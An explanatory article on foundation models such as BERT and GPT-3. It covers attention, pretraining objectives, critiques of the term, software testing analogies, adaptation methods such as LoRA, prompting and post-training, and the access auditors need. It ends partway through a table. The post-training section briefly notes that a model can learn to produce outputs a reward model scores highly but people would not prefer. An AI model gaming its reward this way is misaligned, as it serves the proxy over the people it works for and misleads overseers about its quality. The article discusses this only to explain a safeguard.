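# Foundation models, their adaptation to downstream tasks, and the problem of testing them

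## What is a foundation model?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision at large scale, and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. The term and this definition come from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a report from Stanford University. A developer trains the model once, and then the developer or anyone else with access can adapt it to many downstream tasks, which are particular jobs such as sorting complaints or answering questions about a contract. Self-supervision means that the training exercises come from the data itself. For example, a program hides a word and checks the model's guess against it, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

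Pretraining is the first, general round of training. Adaptation is any step that fits the model to a task, such as training it further on task data (fine-tuning) or giving it a written instruction (a prompt). The model before a given adaptation is called the base model, and the system after it is called the adapted model.

Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford gave BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP as examples of foundation models. BERT came from Google in 2018 and GPT-3 from OpenAI in 2020. Both work on text, whereas CLIP learned from pairs of images and text. Bommasani and colleagues attributed the change to scale and scope rather than to a new technique, since deep neural networks and self-supervised learning had both existed for decades.

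### Tokens, weights and attention

To turn text into numbers that a language model can compute with, a program first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and splits "flightless" into "flight" and "less". Each token is then represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. The smaller version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, while GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), uses 12,288. The model also adds information about each token's position, because it would otherwise lose the order of the words.

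Everything the model does to these vectors depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that start out mostly random. During pretraining, the training program has the model make a prediction, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across billions of tokens. The result is a very large file of numbers that were set by this process rather than chosen by a programmer.

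BERT and GPT-3 share an architecture, the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* for machine translation. Earlier recurrent networks worked through a sentence one position after another, which made training slow. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, and information passes between positions through a step called attention. For every token the model computes three new vectors by multiplying the token's vector with learned weights: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching, and values carry the content. The formula is

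Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens and dₖ is the length of a key. Take the three-word text "dogs chase cats" and suppose that the query of "chase", multiplied with the three keys and divided by √dₖ, gives the scores 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which yields the shares 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for "chase" is then a blend of the three values in those proportions. Without the division by √dₖ, scores would grow with the length of the vectors, and softmax would give nearly the whole share to one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then suffers, because the signal for correcting the weights becomes extremely small.

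A transformer runs several such attention steps, called heads, in parallel, then passes the vector at each position through a small neural network. Together these steps make up one layer, and a transformer has many layers. The larger BERT has 24 and GPT-3 has 96. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

The two families differ in which tokens attention lets a token draw on. In BERT, a token can draw on all the tokens on both sides of it, while in GPT-3 it can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. GPT-3 does this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a share of zero. In the example, "chase" would then blend "dogs" and "chase" at 0.73 and 0.27, and "cats" would contribute nothing.

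### Two training objectives

GPT-3 learned by predicting the next token from the tokens to its left. *XLNet* (2019), a paper on a later pretraining method, prints this objective beside BERT's, which makes them easy to compare. With θ for the weights and x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of a text, pretraining of the GPT type looks for the weights that

maximise Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

The sum runs over all positions t. For example, if each word in "I like Brussels sprouts" is one token, the model has to predict "like" from "I", then "Brussels" from "I like", then "sprouts" from "I like Brussels". Predicting "Brussels" is hard because thousands of words can follow "I like", but predicting "sprouts" is easy.

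BERT's exercise is to fill gaps. The training program hides some of the tokens, and the model predicts them from everything that is still visible:

maximise Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x̂; θ)

Here x̂ is the text with its gaps, and mₜ is 1 for a hidden token and 0 for the rest, so only the gaps count. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the exercise with "I like ___ sprouts". The model can now use the word to the right of the gap to predict the missing one, which is the benefit Devlin and colleagues wanted. They could not have the model predict every word using context from both sides, because in a network of many layers, information about each word would indirectly reach its own prediction and make it trivial.

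One drawback of gap-filling, as *XLNet* points out, is that BERT treats the hidden words as independent of each other. If the program hides both "Brussels" and "sprouts", BERT scores a guess for each gap separately and cannot consider whether the two guesses fit together. Multiplying GPT-3's predictions gives the probability of the whole sentence without assuming that the words are independent. Devlin and colleagues also hid only 15% of tokens, so each pass over a text yields fewer predictions to learn from. In their comparison, BERT needed slightly more training than a left-to-right version, but overtook it in accuracy almost at once.

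Another difficulty is that the gap marker never appears in ordinary use, so Devlin and colleagues varied what the model saw at the chosen positions. For "my dog is hairy", with "hairy" as the word to predict, the program replaces "hairy" with the gap marker 80% of the time and with a random word 10% of the time ("my dog is apple"), and leaves the sentence unchanged the remaining 10% of the time. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT to judge whether one passage followed another in the source or came from elsewhere in the corpus, because question answering and similar tasks depend on how two passages relate.

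The figures below come from Devlin and colleagues and from Brown and colleagues.

| | BERT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of paper | October 2018 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 110 million (Base) and 340 million (Large) | 175 billion |
| Pretraining text | BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2,500 million words) | Filtered Common Crawl, WebText2, two collections of books, English Wikipedia |
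| Amount of training | About 40 passes over 3.3 billion words | 300 billion tokens |
| Longest input | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Exercise | Hidden words, from both sides | Next token, from the left |

GPT-3 has about 500 times as many parameters as the larger version of BERT. Its training text came mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Brown and colleagues filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. They sampled some sources more heavily than others relative to their size. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the training examples, though less than half of its filtered text was used, while Wikipedia supplied 3% and was used 3.4 times over. Brown and colleagues also tried to remove text that overlapped with their planned tests, but a bug in the filter let some through. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect of the overlap afterwards.

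The two objectives suit different work. A GPT-type model writes by predicting a token, appending it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text. In 2025 and 2026, models of this type run chat assistants and coding agents. A BERT-type model produces a vector for each token using the text on both sides of it, which suits sorting or searching existing text. According to Papernotes' *BERT*, a page of notes on the paper, BERT is still the de facto industrial standard for retrieval, classification and the recognition of names in text. That is a judgement, not based on a count of deployed systems, and "standard" may be too strong.

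### Emergence and homogenisation

Bommasani and colleagues sum up the importance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of being explicitly built in. Homogenisation means that more and more applications use the same methods, and lately the same few models.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" traces two trends through thirty years of research. Systems learn more of their behavior from data (emergence), and different applications share more of the same methods (homogenization). Before machine learning spread in the 1990s, programmers specified how a system should solve its task. With machine learning, an algorithm learned this from examples, and one generic algorithm such as logistic regression could serve many applications. Experts still had to write code that turned a sentence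 or an image into useful features. Around 2010, deep learning made much of that work unnecessary because the features emerged in training, and a single network architecture could serve many fields. Foundation models took both trends further from the end of 2018. Whole functions now emerge in training, and applications share the trained model itself.

Bommasani and colleagues' main example of emergence is in-context learning, GPT-3's ability to perform a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. They write that nobody had specifically trained for this ability or anticipated it. The second claim is less convincing, because Brown and colleagues knew of a weak form of the ability in GPT-2, a predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters that scored only 4% on one set of factual questions. They trained GPT-3 to find out whether scale would strengthen the ability,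 though they could not have listed in advance which tasks it would cover.

The evidence for homogenisation in 2021 came from language processing. According to the Stanford report, almost every leading system was adapted from one of a few models, such as BERT and its relatives RoBERTa, BART and T5. Google's search engine used BERT as one of its signals. The time and money needed for pretraining explain much of this. Pretraining BERT took four days on 4 to 16 of Google's Cloud TPU machines, whereas Devlin and colleagues said that any of their fine-tuned results could be reproduced in an hour or less on one machine. GPT-3 reportedly cost $12 million to train (Tech Brew, *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, 2021). Few organisations can pay that, so the rest have good reason to adapt an existing model.

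Homogenisation lets an improvement to a shared model benefit every system that developers build on it, but it also gives those systems a single point of failure. Because the model's abilities emerged, its makers are also unsure what it can do and where it fails. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that aggressive homogenisation under these conditions is "risky business". They wrote in their summary that all adapted models downstream inherit the foundation model's defects, but in their discussion of language processing they wrote only that AI systems "might" inherit the same biases. The weaker claim is safer because adaptation changes a model's behaviour, so a tester has to check case by case whether a particular defect survives.

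### Why "foundation", and who objected

The Stanford group wanted a word for the role these models play. "Language model" was too narrow, since the class also includes models of other things, such as images and proteins, and "self-supervised model" described only the training method. They thought "pretrained model" implied that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), in which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) replied to critics, recounts that the group also considered "base model", "platform model", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", and held a tournament to choose among the candidates. The group chose "foundation" because a foundation is unfinished and someone has to build on it before it is useful, and because a bad one endangers whatever is built on it.

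One critic, the Berkeley computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, disputed the suggestion that language models could serve as the foundation of AI research as a whole in *Response on "Foundation Models"* (Malik, 2021). He allowed that this might be a stronger claim than was intended. He did not object to the method, since his own group had pretrained a vision model on one large set of images and fine-tuned it to detect objects as early as 2014. But he argued that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and he called models trained on text alone "castles in the air", which were useful but lacked that grounding.

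The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to the word "foundation" for a different reason. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (2021), they argued that a foundation in computing is something like an operating system. Programmers can write a word processor because the layer underneath stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. GPT-3 had no such reliability. When Marcus and Davis gave it a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. In a test by the linguist Allyson Ettinger, BERT completed both "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___" with "bird". Bommasani and colleagues had themselves admitted that they could not tell whether the foundation was trustworthy, so Marcus and Davis asked why they had chosen so grand a name.

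Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute objected to the term "foundation model" on political grounds. She told Tech Brew that the models already had a name, and that a new one would separate them from the criticism made under the old one. Someone searching for the new term would not find the case of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her after a dispute over a paper on large language models.

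Stanford HAI narrowed the claim in its reply. The group said it had chosen "foundation" over "foundational" because only the second word implies fundamental principles. A foundation can be shaky, as the group considered existing models to be. It also denied that these models alone are the foundation of AI. It told Malik that a foundation model need not learn from text only, and cited CLIP and MERLOT, a model trained on videos with transcribed speech. It agreed that Whittaker had raised a real risk and asked writers to carry the earlier criticism over to the new term.

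This settles most of the quarrel with Malik, who had objected to a claim that the authors disowned. It answers less of Marcus and Davis's objection, since a reader outside the field who hears "foundation" will probably think of something solid. Some of their evidence is out of date. They complained, for instance, that such models had no natural way to use a database, and developers have since connected GPT-type models to databases, search engines and calculators. But their standard still applies, because anyone who builds on a model needs to test how far they can rely on it.

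### Behavioural and structural testing

Software engineers distinguish tests by what the tester can see. In behavioural or black-box testing, the tester chooses inputs and checks outputs. ISTQB, an international board that certifies software testers, describes black-box techniques as based on a system's specification, without reference to its internal structure. Structural or white-box testing uses that structure. *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives "structural" and "white-box" testing as synonyms and contrasts testing a program's internal workings with testing its functionality. The University of Ottawa's course page *glass-box testing* adds that the tester may observe a program's internal state and possibly manipulate it.

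A ten-line program that calculates postage shows the difference. A parcel of up to 20 kg costs £5 and a heavier one costs £15. Express delivery doubles the price, but no parcel costs more than £25.

```
 1  def postage(weight, express):
 2      if weight > 20:
 3          price = 15
 4      else:
 5          price = 5
 6      if weight == 13:
 7          price = 0
 8      if express:
 9          price = price * 2
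10      return price
```

A behavioural tester works only from the rules, without reading the code. She tries parcels of 20 kg and 21 kg, on either side of the limit, each by ordinary and by express delivery. Three of the four prices are right, but the 21 kg express parcel is priced at £30 instead of £25, so she has found a fault. She has no reason to try 13 kg, so she misses the free postage for that weight in line 7, which is perhaps left over from somebody's experiment.

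A structural tester sees that line at once, or finds it by measuring coverage. ASTQB's *ISTQB Foundation Level Training Videos* name two popular techniques for this. Statement testing checks whether the tests have run each line, and branch testing checks whether each condition has been both true and false. The tests on the four parcels never ran line 7, so the tester adds a 13 kg parcel and gets a price of zero. But suppose she now deletes lines 6 and 7 and tests only two parcels, an ordinary one of 21 kg and an express one of 13 kg. These tests run every remaining line and make both remaining conditions true and false, and both prices are correct. The program still lacks the £25 limit, but coverage cannot reveal this because it measures only the code that was written.

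Both ideas apply to language models, though imperfectly. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) borrowed behavioural testing from software engineering, partly because it lets a tester compare models whose training data and structure are secret. Ettinger's robin sentences are a behavioural test in this sense. But the postage program has three rules, and nobody can write out the rules for a base model that strangers will adapt to tasks its makers never considered. In structural testing, the tester looks at a model's weights or at the activity of its neurons, the individual numbers that the network computes on the way to its output, and may change them to see what happens. Anyone can read what line 7 of the program does, but nobody can tell what one of GPT-3's 175 billion weights does just by looking at it. Statement coverage hardly helps either, because a transformer of this kind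 applies the same operations to every text, so one short sentence runs practically all of its code.

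## How is one model adapted to many tasks?

A developer has to adapt a base model to each task. They can retrain all of its weights, train a small number of extra weights, or leave the weights alone and write a prompt. A simple task for comparing these methods is deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. The usual test is SST-2, a set of excerpts from film reviews. People rated how positive each excerpt was, and SST-2 reduces their ratings to two labels, positive and negative.

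### Fine-tuning every weight

After pretraining, BERT can fill gaps in a text, but it has no output that stands for "positive". Devlin and colleagues dealt with this by putting a special classification token in front of every input. They take the vector at that position after the last layer, which they call C, to represent the whole text. In the smaller BERT, C has 768 numbers. They then add an output layer, a matrix W with one row of 768 weights for each label. Multiplying C by each row gives one score per label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

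p = softmax(CWᵀ),  loss = −log p(correct label)

Suppose people labelled the review "The plot drags, but I laughed all the way home" as positive, but the untrained output layer scores it 0.2 for positive and 1.2 for negative. Softmax turns these scores into 0.27 and 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31. As in pretraining, the training program then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, a quantity called the gradient, and uses it to correct the weights.

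The output layer for film reviews has only 1,536 weights, but fine-tuning also adjusts the 110 million weights from pretraining. This is necessary because the vector C does not summarise a sentence well before fine-tuning. Pretraining used it only to judge whether one passage followed another.

For each task, Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled examples three times in batches of 32. For SST-2, which has 67,000 examples, this meant about 6,300 corrections to the model. They tried four learning rates, which set the size of each correction, and kept the one that did best on development data, a set of labelled examples reserved for such choices. Fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they repeated it with the examples in a different order and new starting values for the output layer, and again kept the best run. The published scores depend on this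 search as well as on the base model.

A developer adapts the model to another task by replacing its output layer. When the task is to find the answer to a question in a passage, the new layer is just two vectors, one used to score each word as the start of the answer and the other to score it as the end. The rest of the model starts from the same pretrained weights for every task, but each task ends up with its own full copy of the model.

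Devlin and colleagues tested BERT on GLUE, a collection of language tasks. These are some of the larger BERT model's results, next to those of OpenAI's first GPT and the best systems before GPT.

| Task | Labelled training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
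| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Average over eight tasks | About 950,000 in total | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

The CoLA figures are correlations multiplied by 100, and the other single-task figures shown are percentages of correct answers. BERT gained only 1.7 points over the earlier best on film reviews, which had many labelled examples. It gained far more on CoLA and RTE, which had few. Pretraining seems to have partly made up for the shortage of labelled examples.

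A pretrained model can sometimes be adapted to a task without fine-tuning all its weights. Devlin and colleagues also froze the smaller BERT, took the vectors from its top four layers and trained a separate small network on them to recognise names in text. This scored 96.1 on development data, against 96.4 for the same BERT with all its weights fine-tuned, so the pretrained vectors already contained much of what the task required.

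### Low-rank adaptation

A full copy for every task is manageable with BERT. With GPT-3, each copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving the pretrained weights as they are and training a small correction to them. Where the base model multiplies a vector x by a weight matrix W, the adapted model computes

h = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

B has as many rows as W but only r columns, and A has r rows and as many columns as W, where r is the rank. For example, with rank 1, if B is the column (2, 0, 1) and A is the row (1, −1, 0), their product is a three-by-three matrix with the rows (2, −2, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row has to be a multiple of A.

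The saving grows with the size of the matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained parameters as r(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the lengths of the vectors that go into the matrix and come out of it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 8, this is

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536

The full matrix has 16,777,216 numbers, so LoRA trains one for every 256.

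Training for film reviews uses the same loss and the same labelled reviews as before, but the program adjusts only A, B and the output layer. Hu and colleagues start A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the base model. They also multiply BAx by a constant divided by the rank r, which reduces the need to search for a new learning rate when a developer changes r.

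They tried this on RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but a better pretraining recipe. They adapted the query and value matrices in each of its 12 layers at rank 8, which comes to 2 × 24 × 768 × 8 = 294,912 trained numbers. Accuracy on SST-2 was 95.1%, against 94.8% for fine-tuning all 125 million weights. The fine-tuning figure came from an earlier paper with its own training choices, so the 0.3-point difference means little. But LoRA clearly did about as well while training far fewer weights.

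Hu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of GPT-3 on several tasks. LoRA scored 74.0% at turning questions into database queries and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference well within the random variation of about half a point. On MNLI, LoRA scored 91.6% and full fine-tuning 89.5%. Using LoRA with rank 4 on the query and value matrices reduced the file for one task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted models would need about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. LoRA also reduced memory use in training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

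After training, a developer can merge BA into W by adding them once and storing the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as the base model. An older method inserts small extra layers, called adapters, which slow the model down. The slowdown was 20 to 30% when Hu and colleagues fed GPT-2 one short text at a time. A tester who receives only the merged weights cannot tell what LoRA contributed without the base model to subtract.

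Rank 1 was enough for some of these tasks, but Hu and colleagues did not expect it to be enough for every task. They said retraining the whole model could do better, for example, on a task in a different language from the one used for pretraining.

Recent models show the same pattern. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) adapted 18 language models, the largest with about 27 billion parameters, to 17 tasks that included text classification and reasoning questions. They applied LoRA to every weight matrix, which they describe as the common choice, rather than to two per layer. At rank 8, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.5%, and going from rank 1 to rank 64 changed accuracy by only 0.3 points. They also tested a smaller "shift adapter", which adds one learned vector per layer, the same for every input. For a model with 1.5 billion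 parameters, the shift adapter has about 40,000 trainable parameters, compared with LoRA's 9.2 million. Its average accuracy across all models was 74.6%. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8% under the same protocol, though this does not prove it is the weaker method, since the protocol may suit small updates better than large ones.

### Learned prompts and prefixes

Another way to leave the weights alone is to train part of the input. A model receives each token as a vector, and nothing requires every vector to belong to a word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put learned vectors in front of the text and called them a soft prompt. To adapt a model to film reviews, a developer might put 20 such vectors in front of each review and train the model to give the right label. Writing P for the learned vectors, x for the review, y for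 the label and θ for the frozen weights, she looks for the P that will

maximise Σ log p(y | P, x; θ)

The sum runs over the labelled reviews. Training propagates the error back through the whole network, as in full fine-tuning, but updates only P. The developer therefore needs gradients, even though she changes none of the model's weights. She usually cannot read the resulting vectors, because they need not match any word in the vocabulary.

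Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, had described a stronger version shortly before, which supplies learned vectors at every layer. Later tokens attend to these vectors as if they were words. In GPT-3, a soft prompt with 20 positions has 20 × 12,288 = 245,760 trained numbers. A prefix of the same length has 96 times as many, about 23.6 million, because each of the 96 layers gets its own vectors. Li and Liang tested their method on writing tasks, such as turning a table into sentences. They trained 0.1% as many parameters as the model had and got results comparable to full fine-tuning when data was plentiful, and better when it was scarce.

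How well soft prompts work depends heavily on the model's size. Lester and colleagues found that they fell short of full fine-tuning on small versions of Google's T5 but caught up as the models grew to billions of parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to methods of this kind, puts that point at about 10 billion parameters. Size alone evidently does not close the gap on every task, though. GPT-3 is far larger than that, but in Hu and colleagues' tests, a soft prompt on it scored 63.1% on writing database queries, 10.7 points below full fine-tuning. On MNLI, it came within a point.

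Hu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply with more than 256 learned positions in a soft prompt, or more than 32 in a prefix. They suspected that so many learned vectors make the input too unlike the pretraining text. Learned vectors also take up room that the task may need, and the model has to process them with every input.

### In-context learning

GPT-3 needed no training at all for a new task. Brown and colleagues distinguished three ways to prompt it. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. A zero-shot prompt for the film review could be:

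```
Decide whether the review is positive or negative.

Review: The plot drags, but I laughed all the way home.
Sentiment:
```

A few-shot prompt can convey the task through examples. The layout below follows one in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), a paper on making such prompts more accurate:

```
Review: Two hours I will never get back.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: A warm, clever film with a perfect ending.
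Sentiment: Positive

Review: The jokes were old when my father was young.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: The plot drags, but I laughed all the way home.
Sentiment:
```

As in pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gives "Positive" 0.12 and "Negative" 0.04, and spreads the rest over other tokens, such as "Mixed". The tester compares only the two labels and records the more probable one, "Positive". If a label consists of several tokens, she multiplies their probabilities. This product tends to be smaller for longer labels, so Brown and colleagues usually compared the likelihood per token.

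On three sets of exam-style questions, they instead divided each answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, because this gave better results on development data. The division corrects for answers that are likely whatever the question. Suppose that without any review in the prompt, "Positive" has a probability of 0.08 and "Negative" 0.01. The ratios are then 0.12 / 0.08 = 1.5 for "Positive" and 0.04 / 0.01 = 4 for "Negative", so the recorded answer changes to "Negative". The model and the prompt are the same in both cases, so a score from in-context learning also depends on how the tester turns the probabilities into an answer.

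Even the choice of label can cause problems. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) describes a test of Meta's Llama 2 on film reviews. Llama 2's vocabulary has no single token for "Positive" or "Negative", so the test used "Pos" and "Neg". But the vocabulary includes "Neg" only with a leading space, and without that space "Neg" received a score of zero on every review.

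Brown and colleagues compared few-shot GPT-3 with fine-tuned models on SuperGLUE, a harder, eight-task successor to GLUE. These are the average score and the scores on four of the tasks.

| SuperGLUE task | BERT Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned result in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over eight tasks | 69.0 | 71.8 | 89.0 |
| Which cause or effect is more plausible? (COPA) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 94.8 |
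| Which name is missing from a news text? (ReCoRD) | 71.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 71.7 | 69.0 | 92.5 |
| Does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? (WiC) | 69.6 | 49.4 | 76.1 |

BERT had learned from 125,000 labelled examples, while each GPT-3 prompt contained 32. For most tasks, Brown and colleagues drew a new set of 32 for every test question, so the whole test used many more than 32 examples, although 32 were enough to write a prompt. GPT-3 was near the top on COPA and ReCoRD but did no better than guessing on WiC. Brown and colleagues noticed that it was generally weak at comparing two sentences.

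*It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) argued that learning from few examples does not require a model as large as GPT-3. It compared GPT-3 on the same benchmark with small models that used PET, a method that rewrites each question as a sentence with a gap to fill. Both got 32 labelled examples per task, but PET could also use up to 20,000 unlabelled ones, which were not in GPT-3's prompts. In-context learning is also not limited to models that predict the next token. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on SuperGLUE and found that its scores rose with the number of examples much as GPT-3's had, with the biggest gain from the first four. But from eight examples on, the scores fell, probably because DeBERTa handles texts of more than 512 tokens poorly.

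Adding examples to the prompt can lower accuracy for other reasons too. In *Calibrate Before Use*, GPT-2 classified 60.0% of film reviews correctly with no examples and 54.5% on average with eight. The wording and layout of the prompt also affect accuracy.

Hu and colleagues compared few-shot prompting with fine-tuning on GPT-3, and fine-tuning scored much higher. On MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%, the model scored 40.6% with six examples in the prompt and 89.5% after fine-tuning. On RTE, the scores were 69.0% and 85.4%. Fine-tuning used vastly more data, so we can't tell much from this comparison about which method makes better use of an example. But the results show that a poor few-shot score is weak evidence of what a base model can do after adaptation.

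### Training between pretraining and release

A model fresh from pretraining may respond to "Is this review positive?" with another question, because questions often come in lists on the web. Developers now usually train a model further before they release it, and they call this stage post-training. It generally begins with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. The objective is the one that Hu and colleagues give for fine-tuning a model of the GPT type. With x for the instruction and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the response, it is to

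maximise Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all response tokens in all the pairs. The pairs can cover different tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a review, writing a summary or writing a line of code. With enough variety, the model learns to follow instructions that were not in the training data.

Instruction tuning requires somebody to supply a good response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses itself, and the training program raises the probability of those that score well. For film reviews, a response could earn a reward of 1 if it names the right label and 0 otherwise. If the model answers the same review eight times and is right six times, the average reward is 0.75. One common method compares each response with this average. The six right answers score 0.25 above it, so the program makes them slightly more likely. The two wrong answers score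 0.75 below it, so the program lowers their probability by a larger step.

A program can check a label, a sum or a piece of code, but not whether an explanation is helpful. For such tasks, developers show people two responses and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. If r₁ is the score of the preferred response and r₂ that of the other, the loss is

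−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the reward model scores the preferred response 2 and the other 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31. A model can learn to produce responses that the reward model scores highly but people would not prefer. Developers therefore often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning.

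A post-trained model can itself be the base model for further adaptation. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues adapted, 14 had been through instruction tuning and training on preferences, and one through instruction tuning only, so the 12.5-point gain from LoRA came mostly on top of earlier adaptation. A company that buys access to a chat model and fits it to film reviews uses the chat model as its base model, while the developer who made the chat model started from the pretrained model.

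### Retrieval, tools and harnesses

A review that calls a film "every bit as good as his last one" may be praise or an insult, depending on what the reviewer thought of the last one. The model needs that information to interpret the review reliably, and retrieval can supply it. A program splits a collection of documents into passages, picks those that best match the input and adds them to the prompt. In a common version, a neural network turns the input and each passage into vectors, and the program picks the passages whose vectors are closest to the input's.

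Retrieval was already in use when GPT-3 came out. Brown and colleagues list a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents and correctly answered 44.5% of a set of real search questions. Few-shot GPT-3, relying only on its weights, answered 29.9%. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2% and the retrieval system 68.0%. Retrieval also lets a developer update the information a system uses by replacing documents, without any training.

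With tools, the model can ask for information itself. It writes a request in an agreed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query. A program recognises the format, carries out the search, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. The software that does this, and that also supplies the model's prompts, memory and retries, is its harness. A small harness for film reviews might work like this:

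```
text = instructions + review
repeat up to 3 times:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply is a search request:
        text = text + reply + search results
    else if reply is "positive" or "negative":
        return reply
return "unsure"
```

Each part of this program affects the result. If the model gives a usable answer nine times out of ten, and the attempts are independent, all three attempts will fail in only one case in a thousand. But a search uses up one of the three attempts, so a model that searches three times always ends with "unsure". Changing the 3 to a 5 changes how the system behaves without changing the model, so the same model can get different scores in different harnesses. Coding agents work on the same principle, with tools for reading files, editing them and running tests.

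### What access each method needs

Anyone who can send text to a model and read the reply can adapt it with a prompt or a harness, but has more limited ways to test it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this level of access, which it calls black-box access, because tests run this way provide concrete evidence about the system itself and their results match how it would behave in practice.

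If a tester can see that a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.75 and "negative" 0.25, she knows which answer it prefers. A service that returns only text will often pick at random in those proportions, so one reply in four would be "negative" and she would have to ask many times to find the preference. The provider may also set a temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 in effect squares and rescales them, turning 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.9 and 0.1. She cannot tell from one reply which temperature was used.

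LoRA, soft prompts and full fine-tuning all require gradients, which someone with the weights can compute. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a service, training the model on a customer's examples without handing over its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into levels. The second level includes fine-tuning without the company's filters, control over how the model picks tokens, and token log probabilities. The paper regards this level as the current state of the art under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It found no leading company that had given evaluators more than the required minimum of 20 business days, which leaves little time to try several adaptations.

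Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's outputs. They call for white-box access, meaning access to weights, neuron activity and gradients, and for documents on how the company trained and tested the model. White-box access lets an auditor fine-tune the model, attack it more effectively and study how it works. Their argument is compatible with treating black-box access as a minimum, and adaptation is a good reason to want more. An auditor who sees only outputs can test the prompts she thinks of, but she cannot find out how the model would behave after somebody fine-tunes it.

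To find out what an adaptation did, a tester has to keep everything else the same. She cannot fully control this with a hosted model, because the provider may change the weights or the harness without changing the model's name. She can ask for a dated version, but she cannot prove from its outputs alone that nothing has changed. The table lists what each method changes and what to hold fixed when repeating a test or comparing two base models.

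| Method | What it changes | Access needed to adapt | What a tester must hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights, plus a new output layer where the task needs one | All weights and their gradients, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Training examples and their order, learning rate, number of passes, starting values, rule for choosing the best run |
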